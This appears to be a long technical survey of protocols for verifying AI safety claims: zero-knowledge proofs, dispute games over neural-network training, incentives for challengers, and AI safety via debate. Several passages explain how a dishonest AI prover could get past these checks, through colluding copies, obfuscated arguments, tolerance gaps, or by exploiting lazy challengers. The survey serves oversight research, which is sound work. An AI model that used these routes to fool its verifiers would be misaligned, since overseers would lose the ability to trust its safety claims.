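A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the referee that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company that sells a loan-approval network to a bank could use one to prove a property of the network while keeping the weights secret. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the company from changing them later. It then proves that the committed weights have the property.

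*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PANDA for this purpose. Both sides know the network's architecture, an input x₀, a distance ε, and a list of inequalities about the outputs. PANDA proves that the inequalities hold for every input whose coordinates are each within ε of those of x₀. For example, a hospital could prove that no small change to one patient's reported symptoms would alter the predicted level of risk.

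PANDA is based on CROWN, a bound propagation method that uses straight lines to bound curved functions. Finding good lines for a function such as the sigmoid takes a long search, and every operation takes far more computation inside a zero-knowledge proof. The prover therefore searches beforehand and proves only that the lines it found are valid. Zhong and colleagues reduced this check to four comparisons per unit. They also replaced the network's fractional numbers with scaled whole numbers, because most zero-knowledge proofs can't handle floating-point arithmetic.

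For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA produced a proof in 5 minutes, and checking it took 10 seconds. Zhong and colleagues compare it with earlier work on fairness, a related property, that handled about 100 parameters.

One proof covers only one input and those near it. Proving the same property for 10,000 patients at 5 minutes each would take about 35 days and would still not cover patients unlike any of them. The bank is better off because it can ask for a new proof with every loan application. If a backdoor let someone reverse the decision by changing the application by less than ε, the claim would be false and the company couldn't feasibly prove it. But an honest company can also fail, because CROWN doesn't split a problem into cases and so can't prove a true property when its straight-line bounds are too loose.

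### A proposal for artificial general intelligence

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021, *Philosophies*) proposed interactive proofs as the basic method for establishing that AI systems far more capable than people are safe. The article makes a good case for the general idea. The referee in an interactive proof can be much weaker than the prover and doesn't need to know how the prover finds its answers, so the method could still work when people no longer understand the AI.

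The concrete methods are much weaker. Carlson assigns a prime number to each axiom and rule of the system that controls the AI's behaviour, and represents a behaviour by the product of the primes involved. In the household robot example, the node "Is task ethical?" is 31, and the path to it is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. A referee can see that 31 divides 558, but this shows only that the robot reached the question, not how it answered. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, so "check that nobody is near, then move" has the same number as "move, then check that nobody is near". Carlson notices this but considers it irrelevant to the test.

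The referee is then supposed to test randomly chosen behaviours. Carlson compares this with Rabin's test for prime numbers, in which each random trial exposes a composite number with probability at least 3/4. A theorem about numbers guarantees that probability, but no such theorem guarantees that an unsafe AI misbehaves in a large share of its possible behaviours. Random tests will nearly always miss a very rare unsafe behaviour. Sum-check avoids this problem by spreading a violation over the whole space, but nothing in the encoding by primes does this.

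The article also describes a better test for tampering with a control program. The test, which is standard for a simple class of programs, turns the original and the current copy into polynomials and compares their values at a random point. In the article's version, however, the prover calculates both values, so a dishonest prover could report two equal numbers. The referee would have to do the calculation itself, which is easy for these programs. Carlson concedes that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient".

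### When the computation consults an oracle

All these protocols assume that the referee has a formula or program for the property. Often it has only an *oracle*, a source of answers that it can query but not inspect. Suppose a safety engineer decides which states of the robot arm are unsafe. The engineer can judge the state (1, 1, 0), but sum-check ends with a question about (7, 3, 10), which is not a state of the arm. There is a polynomial that agrees with the engineer on all eight real states, but to calculate its value at (7, 3, 10), the referee would need the engineer's verdict on all eight. If states had 100 bits, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts.

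A result *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument can handle all computations that query a random oracle, which answers each new question at random. This holds even if the argument is interactive and the liar has limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain the intuition. Suppose a computation asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A single wrong answer changes the result, and the answers follow no pattern, so a referee has to check all of them.

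Chen and colleagues get around this limit in two special cases. In one, the computation is *ε-robust*, which means that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the record with a hash tree.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that the computation produces the claimed result if the oracle's answers are the recorded ones.
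3. The referee picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. If more are wrong, the referee will probably find one. With ε = 1%, a referee who checks 1,000 answers at random has less than a 0.01% chance of missing every wrong one, whether the computation used a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million.

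Two other protocols work even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. Such a prover could break the hash tree, so it can't be made to commit to the record. The referee instead uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, which reads only a few entries and rejects, with high probability, any record that is far from every acceptable one. The referee also has to check that the revealed questions are the ones the computation would have asked. This is straightforward if the questions depend only on the input, but if they depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could adapt the earlier part of the record to the entries the referee asks about. The prover therefore has to send a checksum for each level of questions at the start, which limits what it can change later.

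In the other special case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The referee picks a random point, asks the prover for the value of each polynomial there, and gives the question polynomial's value to the oracle. If any encoded answer is wrong, the oracle's reply will almost certainly differ from the answer polynomial's value, so a single query is enough.

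In the table, the first two protocols have error probability 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels of questions. O leaves out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic ones.

| Computation | Liar's computing power | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions depend only on the input | Unlimited | O(σ/ε) |
| Robust, questions can depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | Õ(σd/ε) |
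| Robust, questions can depend on earlier answers | Limited | O(1/ε) |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Limited | 1 |

The low-degree case doesn't fit human judgement, because a person can't answer questions about points like (7, 3, 10). Chen and colleagues suggest databases instead, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the referee trusts would then have to evaluate that polynomial, whose values generally depend on every entry in the database.

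Robustness seems a more natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right is of little use. But many safety claims are that something never happens, and these are fragile. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and the claim is that a human judge would find none of them harmful. One changed verdict reverses the result, so the protocol needs about as many queries as there are passages. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. With five people per passage there are 50,000 answers, but three changed answers about the same passage still reverse the result. The computation therefore tolerates only two wrong answers in 50,000, so 1/ε is 25,000. That is half as many queries as collecting every answer would take, but still more than one per passage.

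The honest prover also needs the oracle's actual answers. An AI that only predicts what people would say, and is wrong 1% of the time, would pass all 1,000 spot checks less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the referee would have to allow some mismatches. The robust protocols are therefore better suited to overall judgements, such as whether most readers would find the contract clear. To check with only a few human verdicts that no passage is harmful, the referee needs someone to point out a passage that might be harmful, and debate gives this task to a second AI.

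## Two provers and a search for the first wrong step

A second AI can also help when a machine could check every step of an argument but there are too many steps for the referee to check. Suppose two parties run the same long program and report different results. At least one of them is wrong, but the referee can't run the program to find out which. *Refereed delegation* lets the referee get the right result with very little work, as long as at least one party is honest.

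*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to claims about models that the referee can only query. It traces the idea to 1988 work by Uriel Feige and others and 1997 work by Feige and Joe Kilian. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned the idea into a practical protocol. Their prototype, Quin, ran ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers, and the number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of the program's length. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs one round and no hash function but works only for highly parallel computations.

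### Halving the disagreement

Take a program that starts with the number 1 and doubles it eight times. Each player writes down the number after every step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest player | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Liar | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 60 | 120 | 240 |

The *dispute game* then goes as follows:

1. Each player commits to its list with a hash tree, as in the previous section, and reveals the last entry. The results are 256 and 240, so there is a dispute.
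2. Each player reveals the fingerprints of the two halves of its list. The fingerprints for steps 1 to 4 match, so the first difference is somewhere in steps 5 to 8.
3. The players split that half again. The fingerprints for steps 5 and 6 differ, so the search continues there.
4. The fingerprints for step 5 match, so the players first differ at step 6.
5. Both players open step 5, which contains 32. The referee doubles it and gets 64, so the liar loses.

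Eight steps take three rounds of halving. A proof checker's run of 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, takes 30 rounds, and the referee still carries out only one step.

The liar can move the first disagreement but can't remove it. Claiming 17 at step 4, for example, would only move it to step 4. If the liar reveals two fingerprints that don't combine into the one it gave before, or misses a deadline, it loses immediately. The honest player agrees only to correct entries, so the entry before the disputed step is correct, and the referee's calculation has to match the honest player's next entry. The game needs no random questions, and the liar can win only by finding two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

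A real program's state is the entire contents of its memory, which may be far too large to send. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a further hash tree for the memory. It divides 4 gigabytes into 32-byte pieces, which gives a tree with 27 levels. To carry out one instruction, the referee needs only the pieces that the instruction uses and 27 fingerprints to confirm each one. With 32-byte fingerprints, that is roughly 2 kilobytes for an instruction that reads one piece of data. The 30 rounds of halving add less than 4 kilobytes.

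The players have more to do, since a list of 2³⁰ fingerprints fills about 34 gigabytes and updating the memory tree after every instruction slows the program down. They can instead save occasional checkpoints and rerun only the disputed stretch. Conway and colleagues also suggest ways to shorten the game. If the players compare 31 intermediate states in each round instead of one, each round divides the disputed stretch by 32, and 2³⁰ steps take six rounds. If the game can stop at a stretch of 1,024 steps, which one player settles with a succinct argument, it takes only four rounds.

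### Disputes about a safety proof

For a safety claim, the program the players run is the proof checker. The prover publishes the proof and commits to a run in which the checker accepts it. The challenger runs the same checker and objects if it rejects the proof.

An ordinary computer can carry out a billion steps in seconds, so overseers who have one don't need the game for a run of that length. The game becomes useful when the run is much longer or the referee is much weaker. In many dispute games, the referee is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain where every step costs money. According to Conway and colleagues, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would exceed the limit for a whole block of transactions on Ethereum, the blockchain they use.

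The trillion-case certificate from the earlier example would take one processor more than five years to check. With 2,000 processors, each player could finish in about a day, and the referee would still check only one step. The game doesn't reduce each player's work, so having two players at least doubles the total computation. A succinct argument needs only one player but can take far more computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even the best cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

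Some proofs don't require halving. The cases of a neural-network certificate are independent, so a challenger who finds a bad one can give its number. The prover opens that case, and the referee adds up the inequalities. Halving is necessary when a step depends on what earlier steps left in memory. It also helps when a single step involves a long calculation, as can happen in Lean when the kernel has to check whether two terms are equal.

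The challenger only has to run the agreed software correctly, so a slow, trusted computer with enough time can do the job as well as the most capable AI. A search for counterexamples, by contrast, requires ingenuity.

The game settles only whether the checker would accept the proof. If both players had run the faulty version of Lean's kernel on the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, both would have reported "accept" and had nothing to dispute. The game also can't show that the formal statement fails to express what people meant. Disputing a solver's run directly, without a certificate, would be worse. If a rounding error makes the solver answer "holds", an honest challenger who repeats the calculation gets the same wrong answer and has to confirm it.

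### Disputes about neural networks

The same game can settle what a neural network computed or how a company trained it. This matters for safety because a proof about one network is useless if the company runs a different one.

Two honest players can get slightly different outputs because graphics processors add numbers in different orders, depending on their design and sometimes on chance. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if a computer adds from left to right, but 1 if it first cancels the two large numbers. If the players' outputs differ, then under the game's rules, one of them would be judged dishonest. A proof checker that uses exact fractions doesn't have this problem.

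Conway and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the network's numbers with scaled whole numbers, which slightly reduces accuracy, or by using a software library that rounds the same way on every machine. Their game has two phases. The players first find the disputed part of the network, for which they can use graphics processors. They then translate only that part into instructions for a simple virtual processor and narrow the dispute to a single instruction. The virtual processor has at most 4 gigabytes of memory, so it loads data only when it needs them. opML can therefore handle a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, which takes up about 26 gigabytes, on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory.

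Arun and colleagues instead make every machine add in the same order. Their library, RepOps, still calculates the entries of a matrix in parallel, but adds the terms of each entry one after another. The table below shows how much longer the programs took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model and processor | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
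| Llama-1B, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

These costs arise on every run, even if nobody disputes the result. RepOps so far supports only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per player. Companies train large models on many processors at once, often with less precise numbers.

Verde, the dispute game that goes with RepOps, first finds the training step at which the players diverged, then the first differing operation within that step. The players save checkpoints during training and rerun only the disputed stretch, with more closely spaced checkpoints each time. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training and, for Llama-8B, store a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, they repeat about 1% but store a few terabytes.

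The final operation is much larger than a single instruction. It may be a matrix multiplication, although the players can split it into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The referee has to calculate the operation only if the players agree on its inputs but disagree on its output. If they disagree about the structure of the network, the referee checks it against the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the hash trees show where it came from. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. *Refereed Learning*, citing *Verde*, reports that one of the protocols by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum is already in commercial use.

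The bank that orders a loan-approval network could use such a game to check whether the company followed the agreed training procedure. In Verde, the client sets the initial weights and the training data, which prevents the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. But the bank would have to pay a second company to repeat the training, and that company would need the data.

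*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), published at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, allows small differences in results instead of eliminating them. The researchers ran each model on four types of graphics processor and measured how much every operation's output varied. A challenger objects only if a result differs by more than three times that amount. The method made the language model Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower. In tests on four models with about 1,000 to 5,000 operations each, the players needed 11 to 13 rounds to find the disputed operation. The challenger's calculations during a dispute required 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of running the model once.

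A tolerance gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat. Yao and colleagues tested this by making tiny changes after many operations to alter the model's answer. None of the attacks succeeded against the measured tolerances. But a referee can't easily apply these tolerances by itself, because it would need to repeat the operation on comparable hardware. A check that takes less computation uses a mathematical bound on rounding errors. This bound is 100 to 1,000 times looser for the language models, and up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B got past it. In doubtful cases, a committee therefore repeats the operation and votes. The method then depends on most of the committee being honest, while Verde and opML need only one honest player.

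### The honest challenger

Conway and colleagues calculate how much easier it is to find one honest player than an honest majority. If each of ten players is dishonest with probability ½, independently of the others, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time. But ten copies of the same AI model would probably all be honest or all dishonest, and Arun and colleagues warn that players who rent the same data centre could suffer the same fault. If all the players in Verde lie, the referee accepts a wrong result. The referee can still show that all but one of them lied if their results differ, but no dispute begins if they all give the same false result.

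*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) discourages collusion by having two players commit to their results privately and giving a large reward to a player who breaks an agreement to lie and tells the truth. Each colluder then has a reason to betray the other. The reward may not work on two AI systems that care more about getting the false claim accepted.

The honest player also has to be able to reach the referee. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) uses a hash-tree search to let a digital wallet find the current state of Ethereum. Several providers each send the root of a tree that lists the committees responsible for the blockchain over the years. The wallet finds the first committee on which two providers disagree and checks the previous committee's signatures appointing it. For a ten-year history, this was nine times as fast as the existing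 method and used 180 times less data. But an attacker who controls all the wallet's connections can make it accept any state.

The challenger also needs data. If the prover publishes only a fingerprint of the proof, nobody else can run the checker, so the referee should not start the challenge period until the full proof is available. Secret weights create the same problem. TAO is designed mainly for models with public weights, and a company that keeps its weights secret would have to give at least one independent challenger access to them.

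Deadlines prevent a losing player from stalling, but they also let an honest player lose by being offline. An attacker may even block the honest player's messages. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the main blockchain systems of this kind allow roughly seven days for challenges because of this risk. Even if nobody objects, the result isn't final until that period ends. A week's delay might be acceptable before deploying an AI system, but not before each of its actions.

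An attacker can also start many disputes at once. Both sides usually put down a deposit for each dispute, and the loser forfeits theirs. This discourages frivolous challenges, but an honest player with little money may be unable to afford a thousand disputes at once, and resolving them one at a time could take years. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol in which the honest player uses the winnings from each round to pay the deposits for the next, so the number of disputes can roughly double every round. An honest player who starts with one dispute could defeat 1,000 challengers in ten rounds.

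### Why challengers stop checking

Checking is a waste of money if provers never cheat, but if nobody checks, a prover can cheat safely. Conway and colleagues analyse this *verifier's dilemma* as a game. Suppose running the program costs $1 and the prover deposits $100. A false result that nobody challenges earns the prover $50 and costs the challenger $40. Catching a false result earns the challenger a $60 reward. The table gives the challenger's payoff first and the prover's second.

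| | Prover cheats | Prover is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | $59, −$100 | −$1, −$1 |
| Challenger doesn't check | −$40, $50 | $0, −$1 |

No fixed choice is stable. If the prover were always honest, the challenger would stop checking, and the prover would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The prover cheats with a probability equal to the cost of checking divided by the sum of the challenger's reward and loss, which is 1/(60 + 40), or 1%. At that rate, checking and not checking are equally good for the challenger. The challenger checks 34% of the time, which makes cheating and honesty equally good for the prover. About one claim in 150 is therefore both false and accepted.

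In this model, a larger deposit doesn't help by itself. If the deposit rises to $1,000 and the reward stays at $60, the prover still cheats 1% of the time, but the challenger checks only 5% of the time, so more false claims get through. Cheating becomes rarer only if the challenger has more to gain from checking. For example, raising the reward to $960 lowers the cheating rate to 0.1%.

One remedy is to penalise challengers who don't check. In the *attention challenge* that Conway and colleagues adopt, the prover withholds the result at first. Each challenger combines the result with its own address and computes a hash. If the hash falls below a threshold, the challenger has to respond or pay a penalty. A challenger who hasn't run the program doesn't know whether to respond. If checking costs a tenth of a cent and one challenger in a thousand has to respond, a penalty above $1 makes it worthwhile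 to check every time.

This test would need to change for safety proofs. A proof checker's result is either "accept" or "reject", so a lazy challenger could assume "accept" and compute the hash without running the checker. The test should use something that nobody can guess, such as the fingerprint of the whole run. Even then, one challenger could do the work and share the fingerprint with the others.

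Researchers are still working on these incentives. *Looking for Attention* (2025) presents random tests of whether challengers are paying attention, since the system depends on at least one honest and diligent challenger. *Hollow Victory* (2025) examines how malicious provers can exploit the rewards meant for challengers. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) combines contests for checking results with contests for paying attention.

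Yao and colleagues add random audits, which users pay for through their fees. If audits and voluntary challenges together catch 5% of cheating, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the prover saves by cheating, so a company that saves $1 by running a cheaper model would have to lose more than $20 when caught. This could work well for a company that answers millions of cheap requests. But if the company cheated anyway, 95% of the false results would still get through, which is far too many if a single false safety proof could cause irreversible harm. Fines also deter only provers that mind losing money, and an AI system may have nothing that overseers can take away.

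Overseers who depend on a safety proof should therefore always pay to have it checked. This expense is much easier to justify than paying to check every answer a model gives, because a proof needs checking only once. Overseers can pay a challenger to run the checker whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, and have the challenger commit to its run before it sees the prover's commitment. The referee then intervenes only if the two runs differ, and has to carry out only one step. But if that step is to decide whether a passage is harmful, no program can carry it out, and the dispute game becomes a debate with a human referee.

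## Debate when some steps need human judgement

Suppose a prover has a machine-checked proof that a robot arm never hits anyone. The proof applies to a model of the environment, so it gives little assurance about the real arm unless the model covers the relevant hazards, and no program can settle whether it does. An engineer can answer a narrow question, such as whether dust on a lens could make the sensor miss a person, but a full hazard analysis may raise thousands of such questions. In a *debate*, the prover defends the whole analysis, and the challenger tries to lead the engineer to a question on which the analysis fails.

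### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human referee reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example by asking which side said the most useful true thing.

In the robot arm example, the prover might claim that the environment model covers every way the arm could hit someone. The challenger replies that it leaves out people who approach from behind, where the sensor can't see them. The prover answers that a fence keeps them out, and the challenger points out that the fence has a gate for cleaners. The prover then presents the part of the wiring diagram showing that opening the gate cuts the arm's power. If the challenger has no answer, it gives up. The referee has read a few sentences and one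 piece of a diagram instead of the whole analysis.

A referee who stopped at the first convincing statement could easily decide wrongly, since the analysis looked flawed as soon as the challenger mentioned the gate. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the referee's mind. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, because doing so concedes the point.

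The full reason for an answer is the tree of all possible arguments and replies, which is far too large to read. A debate follows only one path through it. If both sides choose their best replies, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can judge which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score. Any evidence the debaters show has to be genuine; for example, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the referee never sees the coin.

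Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In theory, debate can settle very hard questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power. A referee working alone in polynomial time can answer only questions in P. With one debater who supplies a witness, it can check any claim in NP. Each further reply adds another "for all" or "there exists", and with polynomially many replies, debate covers all of PSPACE. The proof is short because the earlier game on logical statements, in which the prover and the challenger take turns picking values, already has the form of a debate.

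Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose a liar claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The liar must split the count between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The challenger knows that the upper half contains only two primes, so it disputes that half. The liar then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the challenger again disputes the upper half. After two more rounds, the liar is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The referee sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and the liar loses.

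For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the referee still only adds pairs of counts and tests one number. The challenger has much more to do because it must work out which half contains the lie. The best prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps.

Unlike the sum-check protocol, a debate always ends with an ordinary question, such as whether 15 is prime or whether a passage in a contract is harmful. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE doesn't depend on how the referee finds the answer, so the referee can ask an oracle, including a human. Chen and colleagues point out that the debate result therefore relativizes, whereas IP = PSPACE does not. If the prover claims that a contract with 10,000 passages contains nothing harmful, the challenger picks one passage, and the claim stands only if a human judges that passage harmless.

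### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems can't take 2⁵⁰ steps to answer a question. A theorem about unlimited debaters leaves open the possibility that an honest debater could win only by a brute-force search that no real system could finish. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed this possibility for a smaller class of problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more time than it would take to solve the problem, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

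1. The prover writes out its whole chain of reasoning, including the human verdict it predicts at every step that needs one.
2. The challenger goes through the same reasoning and names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The referee reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person if the step needs judgement.

If the reasoning has T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, but the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. To stop a debater from adapting its answers to the debate, the referee can question a separate copy of the same model that hasn't seen the debate, a technique called *cross-examination*.

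People often disagree, so a second version treats each verdict as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The prover has to state the probability of each answer. In the paper's example, an AI reviews the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, the referee asks a sample of people and checks whether the fraction who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

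This version works well only if small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper measures this with a number K. If no verdict's probability changes by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability changes by at most K times that amount. If the conclusion depends on the average of 1,000 verdicts, K is about 1. If it requires all 1,000 verdicts to be "yes", K is about 1,000. Lowering the probability of each "yes" from 100% to 99.9% then lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%.

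The number of human verdicts grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the referee would need about 20 million samples of human judgement with the constants in the published proof, although a tighter analysis could probably reduce this considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to check a version of the theorem with somewhat different constants.

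A more serious limitation is that someone has to write out the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to requiring programmers to document all their code so thoroughly that they answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original hope for debate was that the two sides could explore an argument too long to write down, expanding only the parts they disagreed about.

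### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem with debate. A dishonest prover can break an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know the argument contains an error but neither can find it. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

Their example is a prover who claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, such as 8,051, which is 83 × 97. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so the prover can argue that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The challenger has to say which half is wrong. For such a small number it can find the factor 83 and pick the upper half, but for a product of two 300-digit primes, no known method would find a factor in any reasonable time. Yet both sides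 can quickly run the standard Miller–Rabin test, which shows that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor.

A challenger who can't find the factor has to guess. If it picks a half at random in every round, it will reach 83 in roughly one in a hundred debates about 8,051, and it will almost never reach a factor of the 600-digit number. Whenever it misses, the last claim the referee checks is true, so the liar wins.

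In this example, the honest side could present the Miller–Rabin test as its own argument, but in other cases it may have no short argument to present. For instance, two AI systems may both know that hazard analyses for new machines usually miss something, without knowing what a particular analysis has missed. The challenger can then say only that the analysis probably contains an error, and a dishonest challenger could say the same about a perfect analysis.

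Obfuscation isn't a problem in disputes about a proof checker's run. It requires sub-claims that are much harder to settle than to write down, but here each player can find the first wrong step by running the program, which takes no more work than the honest players have already agreed to do.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem by replacing the challenger, which had to find the error, with an *estimator*, which only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then has to show where these estimates are wrong. They compare the estimator to a programmer who reviews someone else's code and can't find the bug, but knows roughly where bugs are likely and can ask for more tests.

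The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a small number of sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to them.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. The referee draws one combination at random from the estimator's probabilities and works out whether it makes the main claim true. If the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
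4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with it in the same way.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the referee compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator rates the main claim as false and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. These estimates are consistent because any one false sub-claim makes the main claim false. If the prover claims that 90% is too low for one of the sub-claims, it gains 0.1 points if that sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation doesn't help it.

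The same kind of argument can cause problems for an honest prover. Suppose the main claim and all ten sub-claims are true, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on any sub-claim, so the prover can expose only a small error. The protocol therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument with ten sub-claims has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each sub-claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

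If ρ is small, a large lie forces detectable errors at lower levels. Take ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting. An estimator that says a true claim is certainly false must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some sub-claim to keep its estimates consistent, then by at least 1/16 at the next level and 1/64 at the last. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each level to the next, so the error at the last level, which people judge, counts most. The estimator gains 1/256 of a point from its first lie and loses 1/64 at the end.

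This leads to two guarantees about the prover's average score for a debate with d levels:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answer to every sub-claim that might come up, scores at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly.

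Soundness doesn't require stability, because a dishonest prover can't gain from an unstable argument. But an honest prover with only unstable arguments may fail to get a true claim accepted. The honest prover needs just one stable way of splitting the claim.

### What the equilibrium means for one safety claim

The soundness guarantee requires the prover to choose its strategy first and the estimator to respond to it. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. If both conditions for completeness hold for nearly all questions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at every such equilibrium. To match this order in training, developers should update the estimator several times for every update of the prover.

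The guarantee is much less useful for a single safety claim, because it covers the average over many questions. A prover could be right about 99.9% of them and still be wrong about the safety claim.

Training also may not find a good estimator. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that nobody can carry out this construction, because it requires already knowing the truth, so the proof shows only that a fairly small estimator exists. The limit on its size also grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims at each level, because it contains the factor q × 2^(3q). That factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 10 billion for ten.

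The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, was wrong. The definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the others, when it should have limited the error in each sub-claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

### Picking a sub-claim without knowing which is false

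The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen soon found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. It appears in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The challenger no longer estimates any probabilities. It either shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a sub-claim at random:

1. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. Both sides have agreed on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and the prover's answers have to support its claim under that rule.
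2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the prover has to defend its answer to that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, a person judges the last claim. The prover wins if it gave the same answer.

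Suppose the prover claims that the robot arm's sensor works in dim light because most of 60 studies support this. It says that 40 of them are sound and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 30 of the studies can really support it, so the prover must be lying about at least 10 of the 40. A challenger who picks one of the 40 at random finds a lie with probability at least 10/40, or 1/4. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of this probability, here 4.

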